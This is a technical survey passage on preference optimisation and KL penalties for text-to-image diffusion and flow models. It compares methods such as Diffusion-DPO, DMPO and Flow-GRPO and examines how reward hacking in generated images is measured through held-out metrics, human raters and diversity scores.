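where $w$ is +1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Here the reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. The code averages the log-ratio over a batch of unrelated examples and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A liked image thus has to gain more probability than the model's general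 drift would explain.

This separates the two numerical cases, giving a lower score to the second, where the model has become worse at the liked image. The implicit rewards for the liked and disliked images are +2 and −2 in the first case, and −2 and −6 in the second. If these images are typical of the batch, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is zero in both cases. With the logistic function as $U$, the utilities sum to 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76 in the first case and 0.12 + 1.00 = 1.12 in the second.

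Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues tried three shapes for $U$. A concave one gives an objective close to Diffusion-DPO. The logistic function worked best. It flattens at both ends, so images whose implicit reward is far from the reference point in either direction have little influence. To get single labels from Pick-a-Pic V2, they counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. They write that training directly on preference data avoids reward hacking. That follows only if hacking means exploiting a separate reward model, because the implicit reward is still a proxy learned from these labels.

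MaPO, or margin-aware preference optimisation, removes the frozen reference model, which also saves memory. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) argues that staying close to the reference model can do harm when the preferred images differ greatly from what the pretrained model makes, for example because people want a particular style. The paper calls this "reference mismatch". MaPO's loss widens the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected images and also raises the likelihood of the preferred ones. The second term restrains the model by penalising it for making the preferred images less likely. This ties the model to the preference data, but nothing in the loss preserves skills that those data do not cover.

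Zhu, Xiao and Honavar introduced DSPO in 2025. It treats the network as a model of the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, and derives a step-wise preference loss from the score instead of from path likelihoods. Li, Xu and colleagues place it among the methods that do not challenge DPO's basic formulation.

### Which KL divergence does DPO minimise?

Li, Xu and colleagues challenge that formulation. The identity behind the tilted distribution shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence between the model and its target, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. They argue that Diffusion-DPO minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$. This distinction is separate from the direction of the KL penalty, which compares the model with the reference. Both divergences have the same minimum if the network can represent the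 target exactly. If it cannot, the forward divergence favours a model that covers the whole target, including the space between its peaks, while the reverse favours one that concentrates on a peak.

The proof assumes a very large number of samples from the reference model instead of each pair, and probabilities computed from the true reward instead of single preference judgements. Real preference data meet neither condition. The divergence also involves a modified model, proportional to $p_\theta^{\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}$, rather than $p_\theta$ itself. The result is better read as a tendency of the loss than as a description of what training on pairs does.

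Their alternative, divergence minimisation preference optimisation (DMPO), keeps Diffusion-DPO's margin $u$ and changes the function applied to it:

$$s\,\ln\frac{s}{1-\alpha} + (1-s)\,\ln\frac{1-s}{\alpha}, \qquad s = \sigma(u)$$

Here $s$ is the model's implied probability of the recorded choice. The expression is the KL divergence of the implied choice probabilities from a target of $1-\alpha$ for the winner and $\alpha$ for the loser. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the loss is zero at a margin of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ and rises again beyond it, so a pair has a finite optimum, unlike in Diffusion-DPO. The pull back towards this optimum from larger margins is weak because the loss there never exceeds 0.01, even at an infinite margin. DMPO also gives the two numerical cases the same loss, since it depends on the errors only through the margin.

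A second theorem states that DMPO follows the gradient of the reinforcement learning objective, under the same idealised sampling and with $\beta = 1$. Training used $\beta$ values between 100 and 6,000. These values also include the number of steps and the step weights, so they are not directly comparable with the theorem's $\beta$, but the training set-up does not fix the theorem's $\beta$ at 1.

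Li, Xu and colleagues illustrated the intended difference with a toy experiment, in which they fine-tuned a small two-dimensional diffusion model towards a preferred distribution with two clusters in the ratio 6:4. The samples from Diffusion-DPO spread out rather evenly, while those from DMPO gathered on the larger cluster. They present DMPO's result as more accurate alignment, but for an image generator it could equally mean losing a kind of picture that people wanted 40% of the time.

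### Flow-DPO and its time-dependent β

On the straight path of flow matching, an error in the predicted velocity corresponds to an error in the noise that is $(1-t)$ times as large, with $t = 1$ as pure noise. Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss gives Flow-DPO, which has velocity errors in place of noise errors and a coefficient that varies with time:

$$\beta_t = \beta\,(1-t)^2$$

At $t = 0.9$ the coefficient is a hundredth of $\beta$, so the gradient starts out a hundred times weaker. But each preference pair keeps its influence until the relative change in error is a hundred times larger, so over a long training run the model can move much further from the reference at high noise. Liu and colleagues found that this schedule led to reward hacking and visual artefacts, and that a constant coefficient avoided them. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which applies preference optimisation to colouring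 old photographs, still states the loss with the $(1-t)^2$ factor.

Neither choice reproduces the path KL. Diffusion-DPO had already dropped the exact step weights. Restoring them for a flow-matching model weights the velocity error by $(1-t)/t$, the same factor as in Flow-GRPO's explicit penalty.

| Weight on the velocity error | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path KL, $(1-t)/t$ | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
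| Flow-DPO as derived, $(1-t)^2$ | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Flow-DPO with constant $\beta$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows the weight at $t = 0.1$ is 81 times the weight at $t = 0.9$. The constant version worked better, though it departs further from the KL-penalised objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that uneven coefficients lead to uneven training because the same network weights serve all noise levels. They also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the network's weights, after finding that updating all the weights could degrade the model or make it collapse. Limiting what training could change was another defence against drift, alongside the reference model in the loss.

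## How reward hacking in images is measured

Any claim that a penalty prevents reward hacking depends on how researchers measure hacking. They use held-out metrics, human comparisons, and scores for how much the images generated for one prompt differ from each other.

### Held-out metrics

In the runs in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the proxy reward and the held-out PickScore rose together early on. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the proxy reward fluctuated or levelled off. The generator sometimes added people that the prompt did not mention, and it drifted towards an anime style when the prompt did not ask for realism.

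An average can hide damage to a minority of images. If nine images out of ten gain 0.1 on a held-out metric and the tenth loses 0.5, the mean still rises by 0.04. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore count images instead of averaging scores. Their joint domination rate is the share of images that score better than the baseline model's on every metric, and their joint collapse rate is the share that score worse on every metric. Their training method reached a joint domination rate of 48% with two metrics but only 17% with four. If training changed nothing and the four metrics were independent, about 6% of images would still score better on all four by chance. Neither rate counts an image that gains on three metrics and loses badly on the fourth.

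### Training on one reward and watching eight metrics

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that produces an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces text. Their findings about reward models should apply fairly well to diffusion, since a reward model receives only the finished image. The speed and order in which quality declined during training may not carry over.

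They trained the generator in four ways:

- on HPS, the human preference score;
- on Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the prompt's objects are present;
- on ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Besides these three scores, the researchers tracked the aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA (which predicts image quality), VQAScore (which measures fit to the prompt) and UnifiedReward (which covers both).

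Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the score being optimised, while human preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered object correctness and consistency with the prompt, and its metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains but only partly prevented reward hacking. Whether a run appears successful therefore depends heavily on the choice of held-out metric. For example, someone who trained on HPS and held out only the aesthetic score would have seen both rise and missed the decline in object correctness and prompt consistency.

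The HPS-trained model made over-saturated images, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes around a central object. All four set-ups produced structural artefacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the trained models on a benchmark called WISE. After training with the HPS reward, the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The 7-billion-parameter version's realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47, although its aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65. If GPT-4o's realism score is taken as the true standard, the same reward improved the small model and damaged the large one. Only automatic judges scored the trained models, so the study does not show how people would have ranked them.

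### Can reward models recognise a broken image?

Hong and colleagues' most useful test used 202 pairs of images labelled by people. Each pair had one clean image and one with visible artefacts, both for the same prompt. A reward model got 1 point if it scored the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scored the flawed image higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Preferred the clean image | Preferred the flawed image | Tie |
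|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

Guessing on 202 pairs gives an expected accuracy of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.035, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA rated the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, but where the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. Artefacts mostly leave these two rewards unchanged, so training on either reward puts little pressure on the model to avoid broken shapes.

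This also weakens a correction that *GDRO* (2026) proposes, which lowers a model's reported reward when its UnifiedReward score drops. The paper calls UnifiedReward an imprecise indicator of hacking, and the 92 ties suggest that UnifiedReward would miss many structural defects.

Hong and colleagues introduced ArtifactReward, in which the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B is asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the normalised probability of the answer "no". An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question, using around 200 labelled images, to separate clean images from flawed ones more reliably. ArtifactReward's accuracy is 0.80, but it may be lower for artefacts unlike those in the labelled images.

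Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training of the larger Janus-Pro raised realism on WISE from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.65 to 0.58. ArtifactReward becomes part of the proxy once it is used in training, so it cannot serve as an independent check on that run. It also scored the flawed image higher in almost a fifth of the pairs, which leaves errors for an optimiser to exploit.

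For language models, *HARVE* (2026) introduces a much larger test of this type, RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers. In its professional-domain pairs, the good and hacked answers have almost the same average length, so a reward model cannot succeed just by preferring shorter or longer text. The 202 artefact pairs are probably the nearest equivalent for images, but they cover only visible artefacts, not unrequested styles or repeated compositions.

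### Errors that metrics share

A held-out metric can reveal only the proxy's errors that it does not share. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) notes that HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore are all versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, fine-tuned on human preferences. The LAION aesthetic predictor also takes CLIP features as input. ImageReward is built on BLIP instead, but it was also trained on human rankings of generated images.

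Ba and colleagues trained a generator for 400 steps with CLIP as the only reward. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, and the score from ICT, another measure of fit to the prompt, rose by 6.2%. Scores from two preference models, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. ICT predicts human choices with 88% accuracy, compared with CLIP's 60%, but an evaluation that held out only ICT would have shown no sign of a problem. The four scores cannot show whether the fit to the prompt really improved or ICT shared some of CLIP's errors.

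Preference data can also give different reward models the same bias. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how strongly each edit correlated with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference model, MPS (0.49). It came fourth for ImageReward (0.30) and was not among the top five for CLIP or the LAION predictor, so the bias probably came from the preference data.

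They then used HPSv2.1 to optimise the starting noise for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For the generator PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.28 to 0.35 even though the images no longer matched the prompt. PickScore would probably be poor at detecting this error because it has the same bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used the same noise-optimisation method and found another error shared by HPS and ImageReward, which both made images of diverse people converge on white subjects.

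Other errors differ between reward models. In tests on filling in missing parts of images, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that PickScore, unlike HPSv2, favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. PickScore could therefore be a good check for over-saturated colours caused by HPS training, though it is a bad check for faces.

A little algebra shows what a stable held-out score can prove. Write the proxy as $\tilde R = R + s + e$ and the held-out metric as $H = R + s + h$, where $R$ is true quality, $s$ is the error they share, and $e$ and $h$ are their separate errors. The change in the held-out metric over training is

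$$\Delta H = \Delta R + \Delta s + \Delta h$$

If $H$ and $h$ have not changed, true quality has fallen by as much as the shared error has grown. Suppose training makes faces more attractive, which adds 0.3 to both scores through shared error, and distorts hands, which lowers true quality by 0.3. The held-out score then stays level even though true quality has fallen.

A falling score is stronger evidence of damage, though $h$ can also cause the fall. *GenEval* (2023) reported that its object detector agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. By 2026, newer generators had made the detector less reliable. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. Because the audit covered only rejected images, it does not show how often GenEval accepts bad ones, which matters more when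 GenEval is the proxy.

Some developers instead test for particular habits. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a vision-language model to answer four yes-or-no questions about each image, to detect styles that the prompt did not request. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks single images for unrequested, garbled text. It also compares the trained model's image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt to find gradual drift, which may be hard to see in a single image. These checks find only the habits they were designed to detect.

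### Human comparisons

Human raters can notice defects that no existing metric covers. They usually see images from two models for the same prompt and choose the better one. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) show how much automatic scores can differ from human judgements. They had three people label each of 27,500 images as a good or bad match for its prompt. On prompts about object counts, PickScore scored a good image above a bad one 73% of the time, ImageReward 66% and CLIP 60%, where chance would give 50%.

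Kim and colleagues' evaluation of fine-tuned models also shows why raters should judge fit to the prompt and image quality separately. Reinforcement learning with their adjusted reward made the images fit the prompt much better but look worse, and a single question about which image was better could have hidden this trade-off. They suspect the result came from tuning the reward on labels that mainly concerned fit.

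Human studies vary in quality. A survey in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found problems with their reliability and transparency. The human evaluation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, used 30 prompts and a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors. With 30 comparisons and no ties, a method no better than its rival has about a 5% chance of winning 20 or more. An author may also recognise the method's typical images even when the labels are hidden.

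Careful raters can still share the proxy's bias, since preference models learn from choices like theirs. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Of the two photographs in each set, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only fidelity and quality. The effect was larger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Human ratings, such as those Fan and colleagues collected for DPOK, are therefore a better check on broken anatomy than on a drift towards attractive faces.

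Raters who compare one image from each model also cannot tell whether a model's images have become less varied. Kim and colleagues showed their raters four images per model at a time, which gave them some chance of noticing repetition.

### Diversity and drift

Diversity is commonly measured as the average cosine distance between all pairs of images for the same prompt. A network first turns each image into a vector of features, scaled to length 1. The cosine distance between two images with features $z$ and $z'$ is then $1 - z\cdot z'$, which is 0 when the features are identical.

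Suppose a generator makes four pictures of a zebra beside a fire hydrant, two in close-up and two from far away. The distance is 0.1 between pictures with the same framing and 0.5 between pictures with different framing. Two of the six pairs have the same framing, so the diversity is

$$\frac{2\times 0.1 + 4\times 0.5}{6} \approx 0.37$$

If fine-tuning makes all four pictures close-ups, it falls to 0.1.

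In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed this score from 64 images per prompt with DreamSim, a feature network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. On GenEval's test prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a diversity score of 0.302. A Flow-GRPO model with a GenEval score of 0.95 had only about half the measured diversity, at 0.155. They also reported ImageReward and PickScore but did not use them to measure hacking, because a score for single images cannot detect near-identical outputs.

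The average distance doesn't measure whether the variety is useful, and random defects can raise it by making images differ more. The average can also overrate a model that produces very few distinct images. A generator that alternates between two pictures at a distance of 1 has an average of 0.5, while one that makes endless different pictures, each 0.3 from every other, has an average of 0.3.

Passaro and colleagues therefore also measured drift with the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of image features from the fine-tuned model with those from the pretrained model. It can detect a shift in style even when diversity is unchanged. But the distance also increases when the model improves, for example when it learns to draw the correct number of objects. With only 64 images per prompt, random variation inflates the distance, and values are comparable only at the same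 sample size.

### A fair test of a penalty

A KL penalty usually slows the rise of the proxy reward, so comparing runs after the same number of training steps is misleading. For example, a run without a penalty might reach a GenEval score of 0.95 after 1,000 steps, and a penalised run might reach it after 3,000. If the images are equally good at that score, the penalty has only delayed the decline in image quality. The penalised run would still look better at 1,000 steps, but stopping the other run earlier would have achieved the same result with less computation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends early stopping as a safeguard even when training combines several rewards.

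Comparing methods at equal proxy reward solves this. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained every method until its aesthetic score approached 6.0 and then compared the other metrics. Passaro and colleagues took from each run the first checkpoint that reached a chosen reward. Results at equal training steps are still useful because they show what a developer gets from a fixed amount of computation and include runs that never reach the target. A curve of held-out quality against proxy reward over the whole run is the most informative result.

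The rule for choosing a checkpoint should also be the same for every method. Kim and colleagues used each reward model's own scores to choose its checkpoint, taking the earliest one at which the number of images scoring higher than the original model's peaked. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training on a reward from the effect of using that reward to decide when to stop.

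Repeating training with several random seeds matters most when the KL penalty is weak or absent. When Passaro and colleagues trained on GenEval with their weakest KL penalty, the Fréchet distance had a standard deviation of 16 across three seeds, compared with 1.7 for the next-weakest penalty. A single run with little or no penalty could therefore make the penalty look much better or worse than it is. Generating more images from one trained model reduces only the sampling noise. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, using four images per prompt instead of one halved the standard error of a checkpoint's score.

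*ReCAST* (2026) has one of the more thorough designs, with 15 matched pairs of runs across five training budgets and three seeds. After training that included OCR accuracy, its method won between 11 and 13 pairs on each of four held-out metrics. After training that included GenEval, it won 9 or 10. If the two methods were equally good, *ReCAST*'s would still win at least 9 of 15 pairs about 30% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence on its own.

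Held-out scores should be independent of the defence under test. Passaro and colleagues left out any comparison that used a feature network related to one in the method's own reward. Human raters should not know which model made which image and should have no stake in the result. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 200 independent comparisons.

Every comparison should include the untuned model, because one method can beat another while both do worse than the untuned model. In *ReCAST*'s GenEval runs, the comparison method scored below the untuned model on three of the four held-out metrics, including HPSv3 and the aesthetic score.

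## Experiments that remove or vary the penalty

The most direct test of a KL penalty is to train two copies of the same generator on the same reward, one with the penalty and one without. If nothing else changes, the penalty caused any difference in results that is larger than the normal variation between runs.

### Early tests on a few prompts

In 2023, Fan and colleagues trained DPOK with and without the KL penalty, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator and ImageReward as the proxy. They trained on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", and scored 50 images from each model. The model with the penalty reached both a high ImageReward score and a high aesthetic score, while the model without it made some images with over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Fifty images give a fair estimate of one model's average, but the experiment doesn't show how much results would vary between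 training runs or whether the effect holds for other prompts.

In supervised fine-tuning on the same prompt, the penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues tried four penalty weights $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 5. KL-D, which adds $\gamma$ to the weight of every training image, barely improved visual quality even at $\gamma = 5$. KL-O, which keeps the network's predictions close to the pretrained model's, reduced over-saturation much more, but ImageReward fell sharply when $\gamma$ was large. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker result of supervised fine-tuning to its fixed set of images.

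In the human study, eight raters compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using 160 images per model from four prompts. They preferred reinforcement learning for both fit to the prompt and image quality. Both models had a KL penalty, so the study did not test the penalty's effect.

Fan and colleagues also trained a penalised model on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a collection of varied test prompts. ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score hardly changed (5.31 to 5.35). There was no unpenalised run on the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the penalty protected the aesthetic score or training ended before over-optimisation began. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding a learned estimate of the expected reward, which makes the policy gradient less noisy, raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51 and the aesthetic score from 5.57 to 5.60. This suggests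 that the optimiser still had room to improve.

The same paper includes a prompt for which staying close to the reference model would be a mistake. Given "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tends to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning produced the flowers and raised ImageReward from −0.52 to 1.12. A strong enough KL penalty would have kept the whiskey, because it penalises all departures from the pretrained model, including those that correct its faults.

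### A sweep with the aesthetic reward

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, replaced the policy gradient with regression. For two denoising paths $a$ and $b$ from the same prompt, the normaliser of the tilted distribution cancels, so the optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x^a_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^a_{0:T})} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^b_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^b_{0:T})} = \frac{\tilde R(x^a_0) - \tilde R(x^b_0)}{\beta}$$

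The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. If the images score 6 and 5 and $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is zero when the log-ratio of the first path exceeds that of the second by 2. Each pair therefore has a finite target, unlike in Diffusion-DPO. The equation is the relative trajectory balance condition with $\log Z$ subtracted out, and it has the same difficulty when the starting noise distribution is fixed.

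Deng and colleagues tested the penalty with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which is easy to exploit because it doesn't take the prompt into account. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 250 epochs of 512 images, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, eventually produced similar images for all 45 animals, regardless of the prompt. PRDP with $\beta = 10$ still produced images of the right animals, and they had a higher aesthetic score than the untuned model's images.

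That comparison changes the training method and the penalty together, so it cannot isolate the penalty's effect. A sweep of $\beta$ within PRDP isolates it better. With $\beta = 0.1$, PRDP also ignored the prompts, and its aesthetic score was even higher than DDPO's. As $\beta$ increased, the held-out HPSv2 and PickScore values recovered. The protection therefore came from the stronger penalty rather than from the regression loss alone. However, the runs were matched by number of epochs rather than by aesthetic score, so the $\beta = 0.1$ run might have looked just as good if it had stopped earlier.

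The value of 10 in the published code corresponds to at most 0.2 in the formula, because the code averages the log-ratio over the 50 denoising steps while the formula sums it. In their other experiments on a small set of prompts, Deng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.00003$, and the HPSv2 score rose from 0.286 to 0.347, a gain of about 2,000 times $\beta$. A gain of 5 aesthetic points at $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that over-optimised, would be only 50 times $\beta$. The penalty in the HPSv2 runs was therefore very weak, so their high scores are not evidence that it prevents reward hacking.

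Those runs also show that including a reference model in the loss does not guarantee stable training. PRDP's images soon turned into noise when there was no limit on how far each update could move the model from its previous version.

Bad images can result from failed optimisation as well as from reward hacking. When Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, it made irrelevant or noisy pictures, and its HPSv2 score on training prompts was 0.246, below the untuned model's 0.269. This drop in the proxy reward means that the optimiser failed. They suspect it failed because each prompt came up only about five times, too few to estimate its average reward.

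### Stable Diffusion 3.5 with and without the penalty

Flow-GRPO provides the most informative comparison. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on each of three rewards, with and without the penalty. They measured the task score on that task's test prompts and the other five scores on DrawBench.

| Training reward | $\beta$ | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
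|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | 0.63 GenEval, 0.59 OCR, 21.72 PickScore | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | 0.04 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR accuracy | 0 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.04 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | 0 | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
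| PickScore | 0.01 | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

With GenEval as the reward, the runs with and without the penalty both reached 0.95, so the comparison is at equal proxy reward. Without the penalty, all five DrawBench scores fell below the untuned model's. DeQA, which measures distortions and damaged textures, fell the most, from 4.07 to 2.77. The penalty prevented about 95% of that drop, but only about 70% of the drop in the aesthetic score. With the penalty, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward ended above their starting values.

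Training on text rendering showed the same pattern with smaller declines. The penalised model was one percentage point less accurate and kept almost all of its image quality.

The held-out scores come from DrawBench prompts, which differ from the object-counting and sign-writing prompts used in training. A low score may therefore mean that the generator lost some of its ability to handle ordinary prompts, rather than that it learned to exploit the object detector's errors. The penalty is meant to prevent both problems, but the table doesn't show which one occurred.

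Tests on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the penalised model's GenEval gains were largely real. A model trained on 60 object classes scored 0.90 on 20 unseen classes, up from 0.64 before fine-tuning. A model trained on prompts for two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. Liu and colleagues also tested the main GenEval model on T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark of compositional prompts. It improved in six of seven categories and declined slightly in the seventh, texture.

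In the PickScore runs, by contrast, every DrawBench score rose above the untuned model's even without the penalty. The penalised run scored slightly better on DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and the unpenalised run scored better on aesthetics. Liu and colleagues suggest that image quality appeared intact because PickScore overlaps with the metrics used to measure it. If so, the scores cannot confirm that quality was preserved.

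The clear damage in the unpenalised run was a collapse in variety. The collapse is obvious in the sample images, but without a diversity score we cannot tell how much of the original variety the penalised model kept. The GenEval rows also lack a diversity score, and Passaro and colleagues found that diversity halved after GenEval training, which suggests that the omission matters there too.

The table reports one value per setting and does not show the spread across training seeds. For GenEval and text rendering, the quality gaps are large and all in the same direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain them. For PickScore, differences such as 1.24 against 1.28 in ImageReward are too small to interpret.

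### The penalty and early stopping

Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in Flow-GRPO is not equivalent to stopping training early. Their learning curves show slower early progress with the penalty, but they report that the penalised model reached the same high reward after longer training, without the loss of image quality. In least-squares problems, by contrast, stopping gradient descent early gives nearly the same solution as penalising the squared distance from the starting point.

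If early stopping worked as well as the penalty, the unpenalised run would at some point have matched the penalised run on both reward and image quality. On text rendering, the penalised run reached an accuracy of 0.92 with a DeQA image-quality score of 4.06, while the unpenalised run ended at 0.93 and 3.66. The untuned model's DeQA score was 4.07, so for the unpenalised run to have matched the penalised one, nearly all of its drop in image quality would have had to occur while accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.93.

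That is unlikely while accuracy is improving steadily, but it could happen if quality kept falling after accuracy had stopped rising. The GenEval result has the same weakness, because both runs ended at 0.95 and the unpenalised one may have reached that level much earlier. Held-out scores from the first unpenalised checkpoint to reach 0.95 would show whether early stopping could have worked as well as the penalty.

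The way GRPO computes advantages gives a reason to expect the penalty and early stopping to differ when rewards are rule-based. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, and Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 images. When all 24 are correct, every advantage is zero and the penalty is the only term left in the gradient for that prompt. If each image independently had a 95% chance of being correct, this would apply to 29% of groups. On those prompts, the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference until some images start to fail again. Lighting, texture and other features the rule ignores can therefore recover without lowering the reward, whereas early stopping can only limit how far they drift.

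If each update shifts a feature that the reward ignores by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01, the feature's typical distance from its starting value after 10,000 updates is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. If a penalty also removes 1% of the accumulated distance at every update, the typical distance levels off at about 0.07, however long training continues. Real updates are not independent random shifts, but the example shows how a penalised run can train for longer and still drift less.

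PickScore gives continuous scores, so 24 images almost never tie, and GRPO's normalisation keeps the reward's influence strong even when the scores are close. The claim of equal reward is also weaker here, since the penalised run achieved 94% of the unpenalised run's gain (1.59 points against 1.69). An earlier unpenalised checkpoint with a PickScore of 23.31 might have produced more diverse images than the final one. Ruling out early stopping as an alternative would require comparing diversity at equal PickScore.

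Early stopping would shorten training, and longer training is one of the penalty's main drawbacks. Liu and colleagues list it as a limitation and report that reward hacking still occurs for some prompts despite the penalty.

### Choosing the coefficient

Comparing no penalty with a single tuned value of $\beta$ cannot show how much the choice of value matters. Liu and colleagues tuned $\beta$ to keep the KL divergence small and nearly constant throughout training, which requires trial runs.

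Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, varied the coefficient over a much wider range. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on PickScore and on HPSv2, with reward backpropagation through the last denoising step. Their penalty was

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c)\|^2$$

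which is the path KL without its step weights. They tried eight values of $\lambda$: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50.

SDXL made high-quality images at $\lambda = 10$, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and worked best at 0.1. The number of coordinates does not explain this gap, because SDXL's compressed images have four times as many at the usual image sizes. A summed penalty would therefore be stronger for SDXL at the same $\lambda$, and one would expect SDXL to need a smaller coefficient.

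The breakdown is odd because a very large penalty should return the pretrained model, so the cause must lie in the training process, not in the optimum. One possibility is overshooting. When plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ minimises $\lambda\delta^2$, each update multiplies the deviation $\delta$ by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$, so the deviation grows at every step once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1. Modern optimisers adapt their step sizes, so the exact threshold would differ, but a strong penalty may still need a lower learning rate. A developer who sees broken images at a high coefficient could wrongly conclude that the penalty is too strict when the learning rate is too high.

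Liu and colleagues tried several values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ for an online version of Flow-DPO, which makes new preference pairs from the model's own images as it trains. Lower values did not always give a higher reward, and very low ones could make training collapse.

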